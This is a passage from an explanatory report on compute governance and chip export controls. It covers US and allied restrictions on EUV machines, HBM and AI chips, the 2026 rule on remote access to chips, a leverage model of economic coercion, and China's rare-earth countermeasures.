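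So it makes sense to use the rankings to decide what to investigate, and to ignore small differences between them. If a supplier on the list turns out to be easy to replace, only a few interviews have been wasted. A subsidy or an export control based on the same mistake would have much more serious consequences, so it should depend on evidence about the product itself.

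## How governments use chokepoints to control access to computing power

Since 2022 the United States has used its position in the chip supply chain to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the standard argument for this kind of policy in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They call it compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling or monitoring the chips and computing power ("compute") that developers need.

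Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are harder to govern than computing power. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm almost for free, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control researchers. A finished model is also hard to contain, because a thief can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

According to Sastry and colleagues, four properties make compute easier to govern. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and work out how many operations they perform per second. Finally, only a few companies can make advanced chips or the tools for them, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

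These properties hold for large data centres but not for every chip. A few smuggled servers are much easier to hide than a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little compute, and that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. They therefore recommend controlling only industrial-scale compute and reviewing the limits regularly.

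### Three aims that need different evidence

A government needs to know different things about a supplier depending on whether it wants to deny chips to a rival, verify an international agreement or protect its own supply.

To deny a rival computing power, a government needs evidence that the rival can't replace the supplier for years. If the rival could build its own version in 18 months, an export ban would delay it by only that long, and the supplier would permanently lose a customer. A ban can still work despite some smuggling. A country that smuggles in a twentieth of the chips it wants is still far behind where it would be without the ban.

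Even small leaks would undermine an agreement between two countries to limit their AI chips. If the world made 10 million a year and inspectors counted 99 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could fill a very large data centre. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which chipmakers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip. They think it would be very hard to build a secret fab for untraced "ghost chips", but a known fab could still underreport its output. Inspectors could check for this by attaching counters to its machines or looking for unexplained purchases of materials.

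Inspectors could also look for unregistered modules by tracking HBM. Each Rubin module needs eight stacks, so 80,000 unaccounted-for stacks could mean 10,000 unregistered modules. Counting EUV machines would be less reliable, because Chinese fabs make AI chips without them, using older lithography machines that are far more numerous. Inspectors would need access to those fabs, which ASML's monopoly on EUV machines wouldn't secure.

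To protect its own supply, a government mainly needs to compare how long a supplier would take to recover with how long stocks would last, as Simchi-Levi and colleagues did at Ford. Krishnan would pair the index of exposure to hostile suppliers with "mobilization elasticity", which measures how well the country could raise output when it had to. The second measure matters because a country exposed to a foreign supplier can still cope if its own factories can expand quickly.

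ASML is a chokepoint for all three purposes, but showing this takes different evidence for each, and market shares and centrality scores don't provide it. A government that wants to deny China EUV machines should study China's progress in optics and light sources. A treaty inspector needs a list of where the existing machines are and how many wafers they process. Taiwan's government should find out how many spare parts TSMC has.

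### How Washington commands companies abroad

ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so the US government has no ordinary authority over either. It reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant that depends on American equipment. Almost every advanced fab uses machines from American companies such as Lam Research, and almost every chip designer uses American software, so the rule can cover nearly all advanced chips. The United States used it against Huawei in 2020.

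Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, uses ASML to explain why a foreign company obeys. Let *V* be the value of the company's business. It accepts an American demand if

*V*(after meeting the demand) ≥ *V*(after suffering the threatened penalty)

Suppose, using invented figures, that ASML earns $10 billion a year, that giving up its Chinese sales would cut this to $8 billion, and that losing its American suppliers would cut it to $3 billion. If the United States threatened to cut off those suppliers, ASML would give up its Chinese sales. The United States could in principle demand concessions worth up to $7 billion a year, the difference between 10 and 3. It can credibly make this threat because ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer makes the light sources for its EUV machines.

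*Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) treats such cases as bargaining problems, in which each side's power depends on what it could do without a deal. Before negotiating, either side can try to improve its own alternatives or weaken the other's. For example, ASML could look for another supplier of light sources, and the US government could make sure that no other supplier was available.

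The United States has mostly relied on persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports under their own laws. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had never allowed EUV exports to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for the more advanced of ASML's older-generation machines, and it added two further models a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the American equipment rules of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions of that year.

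The United States can still threaten to apply its own rule. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended that rule to more chipmaking equipment. The extension exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not exports from South Korea or Taiwan. This gives other governments a fairly clear incentive to adopt their own controls.

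National licensing has the advantage that companies accept their own government's authority. But countries' rules differ, so China can buy from one country what another restricts. In October 2025 a US House committee reported that Chinese companies had bought, mostly legally, $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

### The controls up to December 2026

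The first broad US controls, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, but not older types of chip. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* warned at the time that the controls' long-term effect would depend largely on whether allies joined. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. A year later BIS closed that gap by judging chips on their performance relative to their size instead of the speed of their connections. It also required licences for exports to many more countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through them to China.

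In December 2024 BIS added controls on HBM. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports that the December rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its efforts to build its own chip industry. Only one of the three HBM makers is American, but the foreign direct product rule let the US government restrict the two Korean ones as well.

Concentrated production at TSMC didn't keep its dies from reaching Huawei. TSMC had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's AI processors. Another Chinese chip designer had ordered the dies, and TSMC didn't know they were for Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way.

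Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced chip needs a licence unless the fab or packaging company can show otherwise. The company can do this by dealing with a designer or packager that BIS has approved, or with a designer that meets set criteria (BIS, April 2026). Fabs and packagers now do part of the government's checking, which is practical only because there are so few of them.

The US then dropped one planned control and tightened another. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It also withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese fabs. The two firms needed licences from the end of 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose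 Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) gives BIS's estimate of about 1,000 extra applications a year.

In December 2025 President Trump said that China could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not leading chip, if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now judges applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this applies to chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States.

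This policy differs from denial, because selling good chips to Chinese developers defeats the aim of keeping them short of compute, whatever share of the price the government receives. Supporters answer that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and deprive Huawei of customers. Both effects could be real, but nobody can tell which is larger without knowing how soon Huawei could have supplied those customers.

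### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies anywhere need a licence for such chips. The reminder did not settle the rules for renting them.

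The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up over all the chips involved. An H200 scores about 15,800, so

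12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure, about 750. The data centres that train leading models are far larger. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may need permission if it later starts renting its chips to a restricted customer. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers compute used to train or supply models for restricted companies,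 so operators can't avoid it by training a model themselves and passing it on. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also tightened checks on chip designers. Israeli designers now need individual approval because they can no longer qualify by meeting the general criteria. Four days after the rule took effect, the United States put seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist.

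Some of this may not be legal. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing time wasn't an export, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS still says its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this business, for which companies have built data centres.

The rule is also harder to enforce than a ban on selling chips. BIS can watch TSMC and Nvidia, but now it also has to know who rents from a data centre in Malaysia, who owns the renter, and who will receive the model. It tries to pass this work to chip suppliers by telling them to treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign. Suppliers then have a strong reason to ask, but the answers may be false. Control over the chip supply helps the government make demands of data centres, but the information it needs is scattered among hundreds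 of their customers.

### How much leverage a share of supply gives

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, offer a way to measure the power that comes from controlling part of a rival's supplies. A buyer divides its spending among foreign suppliers whose products are similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily it can switch between them. In the standard model, the buyer's price index *P*, which is the cost of one unit of the best available mix, satisfies

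*P*^(1−σ) = Σ *a*ₖ*p*ₖ^(1−σ)

Here *p*ₖ is supplier *k*'s price and *a*ₖ reflects how useful its product is. Each supplier's part of the sum is proportional to its share of the buyer's spending. If suppliers with a combined share ω stop selling, only 1 − ω of the sum remains, so

new *P* ÷ old *P* = (1 − ω)^(−1/(σ−1))

With σ = 2, losing half of supply doubles the price index and losing 90 percent multiplies it by ten. With σ = 5, losing 90 percent raises it by only 78 percent. The formula requires σ to be greater than 1. As σ approaches 1, the price increase from losing even a small supplier grows without limit, because other suppliers cannot replace what it made.

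To get from the price index to the damage, Maggiori multiplies by the share of the buyer's spending that goes to the input, Ω:

leverage ∝ Ω × log(1 ÷ (1 − ω)) ÷ (σ − 1)

If an input accounts for 2 percent of a buyer's spending and 90 percent of its supply disappears, the buyer's costs rise by about 5 percent when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, but by about 1 percent when it is 5.

The formula shows why the US government needs allies. Suppose a rival buys 40 percent of its machines for one chipmaking step from American companies, 30 percent from Japanese companies, 25 percent from Dutch companies and 5 percent from everyone else. The table shows how many times higher the price index would be.

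| Who stops selling | Share lost | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| United States and Japan | 70% | 11 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| United States, Japan and Netherlands | 95% | 400 | 20 | 2.1 |

The last ally to join adds the most. With σ = 2, adding the Dutch companies' 25 percent raises the price index far more than the American companies' 40 percent does alone. Conversely, if the rival's remaining suppliers grow from 5 to 15 percent, the coalition's share falls from 95 to 85 percent and the price index rises by a factor of 6.7 instead of 20. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2026) argues that a small alternative can therefore remove much of a dominant country's power. Their earlier paper estimates that Russia roughly halved the financial leverage of the American-led coalition between 2014 and 2021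 by developing such alternatives.

The same arithmetic applies to HBM. Micron has 18 percent of the market, so with σ = 2 an American ban that covered only Micron would raise a buyer's price index by 22 percent. A ban that also covered the two Korean makers would remove essentially all of the foreign supply.

Coalitions matter less where one country has a monopoly on something essential. The Netherlands, for example, could deny China EUV machines even if no other country took part. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that products in the same group can replace one another, but a fab can't use an etching machine to print a pattern.

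### Why the unknown elasticity decides the answer

Nobody knows σ for most chip inputs. Clayton and colleagues call it notoriously hard to estimate even for broad categories of trade. Their main calculation uses 6 for all goods together and 1.76 for financial services. With those values, losing 90 percent of foreign supply raises the price index for goods by 58 percent and multiplies the index for financial services by about 21. They conclude that finance is an important source of American power and that China's power comes almost entirely from goods.

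That conclusion may be right, but it is weak evidence about chips. Clayton and colleagues group EUV machines with furniture and shoes in their calculation, and assume that buyers can replace foreign goods fairly easily. Of the 14 countries they chart, China is the least exposed to the American-led coalition, partly because it makes most of what it uses. It would presumably rank higher if the chart covered only advanced chips. The researchers note that broad sectors can hide concentrated inputs, such as rare earths.

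Estimates of σ usually come from how buyers responded to past changes in price. Such estimates are weak evidence about a complete cut-off, especially for machines that only one firm made. The most effective threats also produce no data, because the target gives in before anyone carries them out. σ also depends on how long buyers have to adjust. An HBM buyer has almost no substitute this month but may have one in five years, so σ might be close to 1 for a short embargo and much higher for a long one. Clayton and colleagues say their estimates are for the medium run, after buyers have had a chance to adjust.

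For lithography, the answer depends on how one defines the market. If only EUV machines count, the Netherlands controls the whole market and σ makes no difference. But σ matters a great deal if older machines count too, because a fab can use them to print some fine patterns by exposing the wafer several times, as China has done.

### Do the controls hold China back?

The argument that export controls work is strongest for the inputs that take longest to copy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. It generated EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That would still leave China without commercial EUV production for most of the decade.

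Chinese fabs have gone further with older machines than many people expected. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones by 2023. In December 2025 TechInsights found a Huawei processor made with a newer SMIC process, but that process was still considerably less dense than Samsung's 5-nanometre process or the one TSMC introduced in 2020. The repeated exposures that older machines need take more machine time and create more chances for defects, so a fab that matches a chip's design may still not match its cost or volume.

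Memory may be the tighter limit. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT could make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for roughly 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks each. Huawei had stockpiled foreign HBM before the ban and announced plans to use memory of its own design in 2026. Counterpoint still attributed the whole HBM market in the second quarter of 2026 to the three established makers, so any Chinese output was probably small.

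Developers seem to be affected by the shortage too. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese AI company Moonshot would expect to need at least a year between major models, twice as long as now, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. An AI company has an interest in exaggerating its need for chips, but Chinese companies wouldn't have rented Nvidia chips abroad on such a scale if domestic chips had been as good.

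Kumar (2026) argues in *The Endless Chip War* that American denial of chip technology crippled the Soviet Union's precision weapons and economy. This is an imperfect precedent for controls on China. The Soviet Union had almost no consumer electronics industry, while Chinese chipmakers can sell to the world's largest makers of phones and electric cars and use the income to improve.

The case against the controls is that they give Chinese toolmakers customers they wouldn't otherwise have had. Before 2022, a Chinese fab had little reason to risk its output on an untested Chinese etching machine when it could buy a proven one from Lam. Now it has to worry that Lam's deliveries will stop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Such purchases give Chinese toolmakers the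 practice they need, and foreign toolmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research.

Clayton and colleagues used language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports. They found that Chinese firms responded to the American chip controls by increasing research and development at home, while Western firms mostly reported complying and selling less to China. This method reveals pressure on individual companies that doesn't show up in trade statistics, but it depends on what executives choose to say. Chinese executives have good reason to tell investors and officials that they are working hard on self-reliance.

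It is also hard to know how much of this would have happened without the controls. China set up its main state investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, and self-sufficiency had long been an official goal. The controls probably sped up an existing policy. Years of work on EUV also show that more research doesn't guarantee success.

The two sides often discuss different inputs and periods. For EUV machines and HBM, the evidence favours the view that controls have delayed China by years. For ordinary etching, deposition and cleaning tools, which several companies already make, the more convincing view is that controls speed up substitution. A government that restricts those tools may gain little time and help create a permanent competitor. Accepting faster Chinese progress in the 2030s in exchange for a delay now makes sense if one expects the most important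 AI systems within three years, but not if one expects them in 2045.

Clayton and colleagues also argue that a dominant country can gain by credibly limiting its own use of threats, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. The United States has done nearly the opposite. It has banned sales, allowed some of them for a fee, abandoned one worldwide rule and reinterpreted another, so even a friendly buyer has reason to want a second supplier.

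### What China can withhold

China has chokepoints too, and its export restrictions now reach beyond gallium. Akimitsu gives concentration scores of 8,100 for rare-earth processing and 8,649 for graphite processing, and China dominates both. Rare earths are used in the magnets of motors, including motors in chipmaking equipment. For every mineral with known reserves in Akimitsu's data, refining is more concentrated than reserves. Other countries could therefore build refineries, but this would take years.

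On October 9, 2025, China announced a licensing system much like the foreign direct product rule. It would have covered products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, and officials would have reviewed applications related to advanced chips case by case. Ten days earlier, the United States had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist.

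Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that the United States suspended the rule after China agreed to suspend its October restrictions. Both moves followed a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in South Korea. The United States has since extended its suspension to January 10, 2027, according to PolicyRisk. China clearly had something the United States wanted badly enough to set aside an export control, but the talks also covered tariffs and other trade, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much rare earths influenced the decision.

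The leverage formula would hardly have predicted this. If rare earths make up 0.1 percent of a manufacturer's spending and China controls 90 percent of supply, then with σ = 2 a complete cut-off raises the manufacturer's costs by about a quarter of 1 percent. That might be a fair estimate after new refineries have opened, but in the first months a factory without magnets can't build its motors. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), power comes from combining threats across several economic relationships. In 2025 China needed only a credible threat to withhold a few cheap materials before anyone could find replacements.
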